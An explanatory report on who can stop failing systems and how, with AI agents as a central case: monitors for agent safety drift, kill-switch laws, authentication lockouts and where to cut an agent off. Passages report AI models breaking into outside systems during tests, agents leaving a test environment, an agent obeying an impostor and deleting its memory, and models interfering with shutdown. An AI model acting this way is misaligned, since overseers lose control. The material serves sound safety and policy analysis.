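Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest of them in April. Detection therefore took at most about four months. It may have taken much less, because a company can discover an incident well before announcing it.

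### When no single step looks like a trigger

An agent may read customer records, save a summary and e-mail it to someone outside the company. Each action can be a normal part of the job, but together they may leak private data. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) call this safety drift and try to predict it before the leak occurs.

The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can be reversed. Fixed rules turn these into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that has read a password is at the elevated level. If it then takes an irreversible action over the network, it moves to the violated level and stays there permanently.

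To estimate how likely an agent is to reach that level, they used a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. They recorded an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model as it performed 40 kinds of task in a simulated workplace, and used 285 of the 357 runs to estimate the chances. An agent at the mild level had a 13 per cent chance of violation at the next step, a 74 per cent chance of staying at mild and a 13 per cent chance of moving to elevated, where the chance of violation was 7 per cent a step. Its chance of violation within two steps was therefore

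0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

Over five steps, the average risk reached about 46 per cent, but it varied widely between tasks. From the mild level, it was 85 per cent in research and communication work, such as writing to clients. In system administration and debugging, it stayed below 5 per cent from every level. The monitor therefore estimates the risk separately for each type of task and intervenes when it passes a threshold. This risk corresponds to p in the stop rule, although it concerns a violation that has not yet happened. Whoever deploys the agent sets the threshold, and Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest a lower one for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

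On 72 runs set aside for testing, the monitor flagged 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in four of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms. The warning would give a person time to intervene if the agent paused to wait, but otherwise 3.7 steps might last only seconds.

The type of task seems to account for most of the monitor's success in deciding which runs to flag, so we can learn less from these results about tracking an agent's steps than it first appears. Across all 357 runs, 180 of the 186 violations occurred in communication and data-handling tasks. A rule that flagged every such task before the agent did anything would have caught 97 per cent of violations and raised false alarms in 12 per cent of safe runs, which is about as good as the monitor's score.

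The monitor also cannot read what an agent sends, so a run can count as a violation even if the agent opens a sensitive file and then e-mails only a harmless summary. All 100 communication runs counted as violations, and Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this method may inflate the rate.

Violations were also far more common in the experiment than they would be in most workplaces. Slightly more than half the runs ended in one, which helps explain why 36 of the monitor's 40 alarms were correct. If only one task in 1,000 led to a violation and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would be correct. A company might still use the monitor to ask for a quick human check before an e-mail goes out, but abandoning the task at every alarm would be much too expensive.

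*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the term for a different problem: an agent refuses a harmful request in words but later starts carrying it out. The paper attributes this to software that does not treat the refusal as final, so the agent keeps planning. In this case, the refusal is a clear, early trigger for a stop. If the software ended the task at that point, nobody would have to recognise the danger in the later steps.

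## Who may order the stop and whether they can be reached

Someone who notices a trigger can end the danger only if they have stop authority (permission to halt the system) or can reach someone who does. At an escalator, no time is lost finding that person, because the passer-by who sees the accident is allowed to press the button, is able to, and loses nothing by doing so. In larger systems, different people may see the danger, have permission to stop the system, have the means to stop it, and bear the loss from stopping it, and every message between them uses up part of the time budget.

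### Piper Alpha and its neighbours

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by Occidental Petroleum. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil ashore through a pipeline that Piper also used. On 6 July 1988, an explosion on Piper started a fire, and 167 people died in the disaster. An operator in Piper's control room pressed the emergency shutdown, but this did not stop Claymore or Tartan. Both kept pumping, and pressure in the shared pipeline pushed oil back towards the fire.

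Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, criticised the managers of the two platforms for not stopping production sooner. An earlier stop would have removed one source of fuel, but it might not have saved Piper, because the gas pipelines that burst that night already held enough gas to destroy it.

The crew on Piper had the best view of the danger but could not stop production on the other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. The managers of those platforms could stop it and knew that Piper was on fire, but they could not see clearly what their own oil was doing there. According to popular accounts, Claymore's manager lacked permission from the company's managers ashore. Whether he needed that permission or only wanted it, production continued in the meantime. A needless stop would have lost the companies some production, and the manager who ordered it would have had to explain it, while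 the crew on Piper bore the danger of carrying on.

### The refinery rule

American federal law assigns the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant to "qualified operators". The employee who first sees a hazard may protect himself by refusing work that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him, but his refusal does not shut down the plant. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the right to refuse such work, as Perez explains.

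In August 2012 a pipe began to leak at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Crews looked for the source for more than two hours with the unit still running, until the pipe burst and the escaping vapour caught fire. California then wrote a new rule for its refineries, in force since October 2017. It requires employers to authorize every employee to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to authorize the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one.

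The rule puts fewer people between the employee who sees the danger and the operator who can stop the unit. The operator doesn't have to ask a manager who answers for lost production, and he knows the sequence for shutting the unit down safely. But the employee still has to find the operator and convince him, so the rule depends on the operator being close by and willing to listen.

Some public officials also lack the authority to order a stop. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can only recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a court to close the plant. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can ground aircraft themselves. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the American one on 13 March, before anyone had established the cause.

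Officials who order a stop rarely bear the losses it causes, so they may order one too readily, just as a manager whose output depends on keeping the system running may wait too long. When the US government suspended deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A court blocked the suspension for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government replaced it with another that had the same effect.

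### Whether anyone answers

Suppose the company with the invoice agent gives three people the right to cancel the agent's bank credential, and each of them answers the phone in time with probability 0.8. If any one of them may act alone, the stop fails only when all three are out of reach:

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

If two of them must agree, the stop succeeds when exactly two answer or when all three do:

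(3 × 0.8² × 0.2) + 0.8³ = 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896

If all three must agree, the probability is 0.512, so a company that adopts this rule out of caution will miss almost half the stops it needs.

These figures assume that the three people are unreachable for unrelated reasons. But they may all be asleep at three in the morning, on the same flight or customers of the same phone network. The emergency itself may also make them unreachable, if the fault that misdirects the payments takes down the company's messaging system. Suppose the company measured the 0.8 in drills on ordinary working days, and in one of every 20 real emergencies all three are unreachable for a shared reason. Each figure must then be multiplied by 0.95.

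The last column of the table shows how requiring agreement helps in a false alarm, assuming that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly ordering a stop, independently of the others.

| Who must order the stop | Succeeds, unrelated absences | Succeeds, shared cause in 1 emergency in 20 | Needless stop at a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.992 | 0.942 | 0.271 |
| Any two of three | 0.896 | 0.851 | 0.028 |
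| All three | 0.512 | 0.486 | 0.001 |

When any one holder may order the stop alone, the shared cause raises the chance of failure from 0.8 to 5.8 per cent. Adding more holders helps very little if the same cause removes them all, and even ten could not bring the chance of success above 95 per cent. Adding just one holder in another time zone, on a different phone network, would help more.

If the 0.8 already includes the bad nights, the chance of reaching at least one holder is about 0.946, still far below 0.992. The chance of reaching all three rises to about 0.567, because when absences coincide, there are fewer occasions on which someone is missing.

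The accountant would also do better to call all three people at once. If she has eight minutes in all and waits four minutes for each person before trying the next, she runs out of time before calling the third, and her chance of success is 0.96 instead of 0.992.

### Should everyone present have the right to stop?

A company can avoid the phone calls altogether by letting whoever is there stop the system. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

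1. The first person to see the danger is often someone who merely happens to be there.
2. The harm may be complete before that person can reach a designated holder.
3. That person can carry out the stop safely without special training.
4. Needless stops, taken together, cost less than the harm that would follow if people had to wait for permission.
5. Everyone present should therefore have the right to stop the system.

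Railways long ago gave their staff a way to stop trains. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, required drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others who worked near the line to carry detonators, small charges that exploded under a passing wheel. Any of them could place one on the rail, and a driver who heard it had to stop. If no further signal came, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

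Letting the public stop a system makes premise 4 harder to defend. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each. Fines deter some people, but when anyone can press the button, it is hard to find out afterwards who did. Premise 3 fails wherever an abrupt halt is dangerous, which is why California lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown but not order one.

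On British railways, a passenger alarm now applies the brakes only while the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This prevents needless halts in tunnels, but it means passengers can only request a stop between stations. At London's Holland Park station in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. In 2023, around 100 passengers evacuated themselves from a train at Clapham Common in similar circumstances.

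The argument is convincing for machines that are safe to halt and easy to restart, but harder to apply to software. A prankster has to be at the station to press an escalator's button, but people can reach an internet service from anywhere, so a right for "everyone present" could extend to any stranger. A company might instead let everyone on shift order a pause that is easy to undo, and let fewer people decide to shut the software down for good. An employee who paused the invoice agent for ten minutes without good reason would delay some payments.

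### When the power to stop is itself a danger

Some designers go further and argue that nobody should hold stop authority permanently. Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, runs on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold customers' money and carry out trades without anyone's approval. In the second version of its system, an emergency group could pause a new pool of money only for a limited period, the pause window. The case for such a limit can be put in five steps:

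1. Anyone who can pause a pool can interfere with customers' use of their own money.
2. The holder may do so by mistake, from malice or under pressure, or a thief may steal the holder's access.
3. That risk lasts as long as the power does.
4. The need for the power shrinks as the program proves itself in use.
5. The power should therefore expire.

On 3 November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in one family of Balancer's pools and drained them. Outside analysts put the losses at more than $100 million. Balancer announced that it had paused every affected pool it still could, but that many had been running for years and were outside their pause window. Its staff knew of the attack and were ready to act, but their authority to pause those pools had expired.

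Premise 4 was false for these programs. The years without a theft meant only that nobody had yet exploited the error. But premise 3 still has some force. If a permanent power to pause carried a 1 per cent chance of misuse each year, the chance of at least one misuse in ten years would be about 10 per cent. One theft that a pause might have stopped does not settle which risk was greater, because nobody can see any abuses that the expiry prevented.

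Limits other than an expiry date can also reduce misuse. A holder might be able to freeze money but not move it, and each freeze might end after a few days unless a larger group extended it. Either limit would reduce the damage from a stolen key while still letting someone act in the first minutes of an attack.

The same worry arises when a government holds the power to stop a system. When Anthropic contested the June 2026 order against two of its models, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

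### What was missing in 1,213 AI incidents

Perez's study of AI incidents offers some evidence of how often the authority to stop a system is missing. In about 80 per cent of the incidents, nobody stopped what was happening. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified them under Perez's fixed instructions, and he excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

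Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops that did occur. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system caused the other 32.

Among the 972 incidents without a stop, the study classified 340 as cases where a stop was available but no one used it. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but either the authority to order it or the technical means to carry it out was missing.

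| Type of harm | Incidents | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 128 (92%) | 11 (8%) |
| Societal | 143 | 129 (90%) | 14 (10%) |
| Informational | 286 | 236 (83%) | 50 (17%) |
| Physical | 64 | 13 (20%) | 51 (80%) |

No one had the authority to stop COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Anyone who ran it had the means to switch it off, but no institution was responsible for suspending it when evidence of bias appeared. When a Tesla drove under a white trailer in 2016, the means were missing. Its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky, so a law giving someone the right to stop the car would not have helped the driver.

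For systems that act over many steps with little supervision, the technical means to stop them were missing in 30 cases and the authority to do so in five. But people stopped these systems in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for the least autonomous systems. Perez cautions that the classification by autonomy is the least reliable part of the data.

The overall split between authority and technical means depends heavily on how the study treats deepfakes and similar content. Perez classified these cases as lacking a legal duty and remedy, although he also wrote in his instructions that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Reclassifying 191 of the 506 "authority" cases as technical would reverse the majority. The difference between physical harm and the other types is much larger, so it would remain even if many cases were reclassified. But the physical group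 contains only 64 incidents, and 18 of its 51 technical gaps involve chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. Agreement does not guarantee that a classification is right, since Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five.

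The 80 per cent is also not the failure rate of emergency stops, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to be recorded. Perez did not count a company's withdrawal of a system as a stop if the harm was already complete.

### What the law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Once it applies, providers must build these systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, and the organisation that uses the system must ensure that someone carries them out.

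The article doesn't specify what evidence justifies a stop, how quickly an overseer must be reachable, or who is responsible if a stop fails or proves unnecessary. The Act doesn't define a safe state either. Another provision requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it poses a risk, and national authorities can take systems off the market, but no public authority may use the stop button itself. Some of this vagueness is defensible, since stopping a hiring program safely has little in common with stopping a medical device safely. But the Act could have required each provider to set and publish a deadline for reaching the overseer.

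Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement to stop in only seven. Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Agency heads, like the riders at Davis station, may leave the decision to one another. By the arithmetic above, it is almost certain that one of so many people can be reached, but only if each would treat the decision as their own responsibility. Vietnam's law gives both companies and state agencies the authority to stop a system after a serious incident, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he examined.

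The United States has no comparable law. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create one for systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a system and offer it to others. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off users and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after a "covered incident". A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day if it disobeyed. The government would also check that the company had carried out the order.

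Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with the Republican Nathaniel Moran as its only cosponsor. It went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and had not become law by the beginning of October. California has also considered proposals without enacting them. In 2024, the governor vetoed one that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully. Another proposal this year would have paused a companion chatbot if a user showed signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

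Congressman Ted Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, according to his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Supporters quoted there say that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems, and that developers who can will be able to release products faster and sell them for riskier uses.

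TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that an order to shut down a model could interrupt the work of businesses that depend on it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, but for emergency orders it requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident. Perez objects that the bill does not cover the servers, processors and power supply that a system runs on.

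The procedure may also be too slow. The Secretary must act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If all four had to be reached and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being available in time, the order would be in time in only 41 per cent of cases. The Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. At the average rate of Knight Capital's losses, damage would have taken about ten minutes to reach $100 million, and only then could the consultation have begun. Other kinds, including sabotage of a shutdown and a system's pursuit of a goal its developer did not intend, require no minimum harm, so the Secretary could sometimes act earlier.

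The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack grew out of an internal test at OpenAI. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the attack is excluded. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Coverage is also uncertain because the bill applies to technology that a company makes available to others, and one of the models involved had not yet been released, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

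## Proving authority when login systems are failing

A holder who answers the phone at once may still have to prove their identity to a computer before they can stop the system. In the invoice example, the colleague who can cancel the agent's bank credential first has to log in to the bank. Logging in is a form of authentication, which checks that a person or program is who or what they claim to be. Authorization determines what that person or program may do. If the login page is down, the colleague is still authorized, because she is still on the bank's list of people who may cancel credentials, but she can't cancel the credential until she proves her identity.

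Authentication for a stop can lock out the person authorized to order it, or let an impostor order it. Stricter checks usually make impersonation harder and lockouts more likely. If a bank requires a code sent to the authorized person's phone as well as her password, a thief who has only the password can't order a stop, but neither can she when the phone network is down.

People need an emergency stop when something has already failed, and that may well be something the login needs. Suppose a login needs a password server, a phone network and a test that the user is human, and each works 99.9 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three work 99.7 per cent of the time, but the chance of a lockout may be higher in an emergency.

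### Lockouts that the emergency causes

Shared fate means that the way to stop a failing system depends on that same system. Facebook lost control of its network in this way on 4 October 2021. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that engineers doing routine maintenance had issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the private network that joins the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres, and a bug kept the program that should have blocked it from doing so.

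Facebook's DNS servers, which turn names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use, could then no longer reach the data centres. The servers were still working, but they withdrew from the internet because Facebook had designed them to do so when they lost that connection. This automatic stop prevented users from finding Facebook, and the loss of DNS broke many of its engineers' tools for investigating outages.

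To restart their network during an outage, Facebook's engineers needed the same access they would have needed to stop it. Both their normal remote connection and a separate one outside the main network were down. Facebook therefore sent people to the data centres, where strict security delayed them first in entering the buildings and then in working on the routers, which are hard to modify even in person. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage* reported, citing the New York Times, that employees' digital badges had stopped working. Facebook's account doesn't mention badges, only the extra time it took to activate secure access procedures. Data Center Dynamics adds that staff could not use a security login that ran on Facebook.

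*How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) describes an outage that lasted about six hours. The engineers could not prove to the equipment that they had the right to act, or give it a command, even though people had noticed the outage and nobody disputed that right. They regained access by passing the security checks in person, then confirmed the cause and restored the backbone.

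Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, thought better daily protection against intruders was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That may be right for a social network that can survive a few hours offline. If operators had only had a few minutes to stop a system, the same security would have made that impossible.

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, locked out many of its customers on 18 November 2025. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the outage to an oversized file that crashed the software handling this traffic. An older version of the software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people.

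Such a customer was authorized to switch off the blocking rule, and most of the dashboard, the website for changing such settings, still worked. But to log in, the customer had to pass Turnstile, Cloudflare's test that a visitor is human, which had failed along with the rest of the network. Customers who had already logged in kept their access, as did those with service tokens, which let a program connect without the login page.

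The authentication step failed. Logins were impaired from 11:30 until 13:10, when Cloudflare routed Workers KV, a data store that the dashboard relied on, around the failing software. After the main repair, a rush of delayed logins overloaded the dashboard for another 50 minutes.

Cloudflare had a warning five months earlier, when a failure in infrastructure that Workers KV relied on took down Turnstile and parts of the dashboard together (Hartman and Desai, 2025, *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*).

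Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company's security systems also kept some staff from the tools they needed to end its November outage. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, and only a handful of people had an emergency way around those products. In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had built backup routes to 18 key services.

### Other ways in

A company that wants to avoid shared fate has to arrange another way in beforehand. One is break-glass access, an emergency login that the company keeps apart from the normal one and whose every use it logs and reviews. Microsoft recommends these steps for its cloud login service:

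1. Create at least two accounts that do not depend on the company's own login server.
2. Give them a different proof of identity from the one administrators normally use, such as a hardware key instead of a phone app.
3. Exempt them from company policies that could block a login, such as a rule that only approved computers may connect.
4. Keep the keys in separate fireproof safes.
5. Alert other administrators whenever anyone uses an account, and check afterwards whether the use was justified.

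The drawback is that two accounts have almost unlimited power over the system. Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* warns that special accounts whose access can't be revoked in the normal way are very attractive to attackers.

Break-glass accounts can also stop working without anyone noticing. The security firm NVISO (2024) warned that from 15 October 2024 Microsoft would require more than a password from everyone logging in to its main administration sites, including users of emergency accounts. An account with only a long password would have worked until Microsoft enforced the rule, and then failed. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends that companies exempt one account from the extra proof of identity. But this exemption doesn't switch off Microsoft's own requirement, as an answer on Microsoft's support forum explains.

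Microsoft advises testing emergency access accounts at least every 90 days. Suppose an account breaks once a year on average and nobody notices until the next test. With tests every 90 days, the account is unusable for an average of 45 days a year, or about 12 per cent of the time. If two accounts break independently, both are unusable about 1.5 per cent of the time. But a new login rule could break every account at once, so adding a third would not help. Testing weekly would still help, because it would cut the time each account is unusable from 12 per cent to about 1 per cent.

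A hardware key is a small device that holds a secret number, which never leaves it. The login server sends the key a random message, the key signs the message with a calculation that requires the secret, and the server checks the result. The holder needs no phone signal, and a thief can't copy the secret from a distance, but the login server must still be running.

The keys are cheap, but fetching one takes time. If the safe is half an hour away, nobody can fetch the key within the accountant's 20 minutes. Keys also become unavailable when people lose them, or when the only person who knows the safe's combination leaves.

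Some organisations make credentials expire within hours to limit the damage if they are stolen. Google calls such a credential a time bomb if an outage outlasts it. For example, one issued for eight hours at nine in the morning stops working at five in the afternoon, even if someone still needs it to fix a failure. Microsoft says that emergency credentials must not expire, but then a thief can also use them for longer.

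A channel outside the main network lets someone authorized to stop the system send the stop order, or reach someone who can, when the usual connection is down. Facebook's separate connection was down along with its main one, so having two connections is not enough. Microsoft recommends two network paths that don't share a cause of failure, such as an office's wireless network and a mobile phone provider. The company has to pay for both and protect both from intruders.

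Fallback channels become unreliable when something they depend on changes. Google notes that phone conference calls, a traditional fallback, increasingly run over the internet. Staff also forget how to use tools they rarely need. Even channels that share no dependencies can fail at the same time by chance. Cloudflare hosts its public status page entirely outside its own network, yet the page went down during the November outage, which led some of the team to suspect an attack.

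A company can also prepare a pre-signed stop order. The holder of a secret key writes a message such as "suspend all payments by the invoice agent", signs it in advance with the key and stores it where several people can get it. The payment program has the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. In an emergency, anyone with the order can deliver it, and the program checks the signature without contacting a login server. People who encrypt e-mail with PGP have long prepared a similar message to declare their key invalid if they lose it.

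A thief who finds a signed stop order can use it too, so the signature should cover the exact action, which limits the thief to the stop the order names. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites released agent products in which the command that ran was not the one a person had approved. The program should also accept each order only once, or an eavesdropper could repeat it. Orders become invalid when the company replaces the signing key or moves the payments to another program. A full test uses up an order, so the company needs spares.

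Local physical controls, such as a circuit breaker or a hand-operated valve, need no login, but someone has to be nearby to use them. Anyone who can reach the control can use it, so a locked door has to keep unauthorized people out. Customers of a cloud service usually have no such control, and the accountant can't cut power to the bank's computers. A physical control may no longer stop the machine after an electrician rewires the room, or after someone adds a backup battery that keeps the machine running when the breaker opens.

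### When an impostor gives the order

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Discord, a chat service, in which a researcher used the display name of an AI agent's owner to give the agent instructions. In the channel where the researcher had already talked to the agent, it detected that the account's permanent ID was not the owner's and refused. In a new private channel, the agent had no record of that exchange, relied mainly on the name and the tone of the messages, and obeyed.

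This time it deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and handed over administrative access. The summary of the case says it also obeyed the order to shut down, but a screenshot caption says only that it began preparing to shut down. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the case shows that the error is possible but not how common it is.

The shutdown was the least harmful of these orders. After regaining control of the agent, an owner can restart it but may be unable to recover its memory. The agent accepted one weak proof of identity, a display name, for any order an owner might give. If the display name had authorized only a pause, the researcher could have interrupted the agent's work but not taken control of the agent.

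Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the impostor gives it. *Approve What, Exactly?* describes two more cases from the same tests. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but the stranger who had requested the reset answered both times. In the other case, two agents rightly distrusted an e-mail, but then tried to verify the owner's Discord account by messaging that same account, which might have been compromised.

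An impostor may also want to trigger a stop. In another of the tests by Shapira and colleagues, an agent followed a stranger's instructions and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. Attackers can also try to take control of the equipment that performs a stop. In 2017, intruders used malware now known as Triton to attack the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers shut the process down when conditions become dangerous.

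Someone who controls such a computer can cause needless shutdowns or keep the plant running when it should stop. At the Saudi plant, some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, and the investigation uncovered the malware. The shutdown interrupted production, but a controller that had silently stopped protecting the plant would have been far more dangerous.

Altering or disabling a stop should require strong proof of authority, even where pressing it requires none, because someone who changes the controller's program can remove the protection without anyone noticing. A stranger who presses the button causes one interruption. One safeguard against unauthorized changes is a physical switch on the controller that someone must turn before its program can be changed.

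### Should stopping need weaker proof than starting?

The case for asking less of someone who wants to stop a system can be put like this:

1. A needless stop costs less than a missed one.
2. People can undo a needless stop.
3. Attackers gain little by causing one.
4. Weaker proof locks out fewer rightful holders.
5. Stopping should therefore need weaker proof than starting.

How much weaker depends on the balance between the two errors. If E is the number of emergencies a year, q the chance of a lockout in each, H the harm from a missed stop, N the number of needless stops a year and C the cost of each, then

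expected yearly loss = (E × q × H) + (N × C)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system has two emergencies a year and each missed stop costs $1 million. A strict login that locks out the authorized person in one emergency in ten costs $200,000 a year in missed stops. A short code that fails one time in 100 costs $20,000. The code is better as long as the extra needless stops it permits cost less than $180,000 a year. If each needless stop costs $500, the code is better with fewer than 360 extra stops a year, but if each costs $5 million, even one every 25 years is too many.

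C has to cover the whole interruption, and undoing a stop can take much longer than ordering it. Perez notes that after Anthropic withdrew the two models on 12 June 2026, it restored access in stages and did not finish until 1 July.

A needless stop of a factory press wastes a few minutes and perhaps a half-formed part, the operator can restart the press, and a saboteur has to be in the factory. These conditions support letting anyone present push the stop button and requiring a separate, deliberate act to restart. Under ISO 13850, releasing the emergency stop must not by itself restart the machine. But if the company also connects the stop to a network, an intruder could halt every press from another country and demand money to leave them alone. A remote stop therefore needs a proper login, even though the button doesn't.

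A patient on a hospital ventilator may die within minutes without it, so a needless stop can do as much harm as a missed one. A criminal who could stop ventilators remotely could also use that power for extortion. When a ventilator malfunctions, staff disconnect the patient and pump air by hand. These considerations support having a stop at the bedside, where someone can take over the patient's breathing, and no remote stop.

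But the hospital may also run a central service that sends settings to its ventilators. If each ventilator safely keeps its last good settings when the connection drops, a needless disconnection does little immediate harm, staff can reverse it, and an attacker would gain little by causing one. The hospital could then let any nurse on the ward cut the connection without a login if wrong settings began to arrive.

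On an electricity grid, the premises hold only for small stops. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second based on a measurement, and customers often keep their supply by another route. Disconnecting a whole region can endanger people who depend on electricity, and operators may need hours or days to bring power stations and demand back into balance. Facebook faced a smaller version of this problem in 2021, after power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. Engineers restored services gradually because a sudden surge could have put electrical systems at risk.

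Attackers have also used disconnection to cause harm. In December 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies, cutting off about 225,000 customers for several hours. The companies restored power by sending staff to operate equipment by hand. This supports disconnecting a single line automatically, without a login. An order to disconnect a region should require strong proof of authority and a second person's agreement, and substations should have manual controls in case the login system fails.

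## Choosing what to shut off

A grid operator who has proved they are authorized to disconnect customers must still decide whether to cut off one line or a whole region. People who stop automated services face a similar choice. Their aim is containment, or removing the system's ability to cause further effects.

Containing a system is different from repairing it or undoing the harm. Disconnecting Knight Capital's order program, SMARS, from the exchanges would have contained it, but the firm would still have had the fault and the unwanted shares. Ending a process, meaning one running copy of a program, may not contain the system. After staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, ending the program on the eighth would have left the other seven sending unwanted orders.

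### Six places to cut

An agent's actions pass through several steps before they reach a bank account or a machine, and people can cut off the agent at any of these steps.

**The running process.** An administrator can usually end the agent's program within seconds, which stops the agent from planning anything more. But Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that the agent's authority may already have spread to tasks on other computers, credentials, scheduled triggers and queues. Many companies also run a supervisor program that restarts any program that stops, so the administrator has to change the supervisor's settings too. Some models have interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests, which is one reason to place the controls outside the agent.

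The most direct way to end a process is to cut the power to its computer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single power supply to cut. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. They would first have to find the computers it was running on. Governments also can't count on stopping a system by cutting grid power, because data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power.

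**Access to the model.** Most agents send text to a model on another company's servers and receive the next step in reply. The company using the agent can cancel its access key, or the model's provider can refuse its requests. The agent's next request then fails, and it can't choose any new actions. Other programs still carry out the instructions it has already given them. Some agents switch to a second model when the first doesn't respond, so access to both must be cut off.

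**Credentials.** Cancelling a password or key stops the agent from using whatever that credential opens. The account owner can often do this in a minute or two, but the cancellation may take much longer to have any effect.

**Network paths.** A network administrator can block the agent's connections within seconds, but some firewalls check only new connections, so those already open keep working. The block does not stop work on the agent's own computer, and blocked messages may wait in a queue and go out when someone reopens the path. The block should leave open any connection staff need to control the system, or they will lock themselves out as Facebook did.

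**Tools and accounts.** The bank, e-mail provider or database that carries out the agent's requests can refuse them. This works even if the requests come from a copy of the agent or from another program it started. But someone has to reach the service's owner and convince them, which may take hours, and blocking an account may also cut off other people who need it.

**Machines.** If an agent drives a robot or opens a valve, someone nearby can stop the equipment with its own switch, ideally one that doesn't depend on the agent's software. The machine may stop in under a second. Whether to cut its power at once depends on the stop categories described earlier. The agent keeps running and can still send commands to any other machine it controls.

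### What each cut does to the invoice agent

The accountant notices the duplicate payment at ten o'clock. At that point, thirty approved payments are waiting, a retry is due at 10:15, and the bank has a file of transfers scheduled for noon. The agent doesn't control any machinery, so five possible shutoff points remain.

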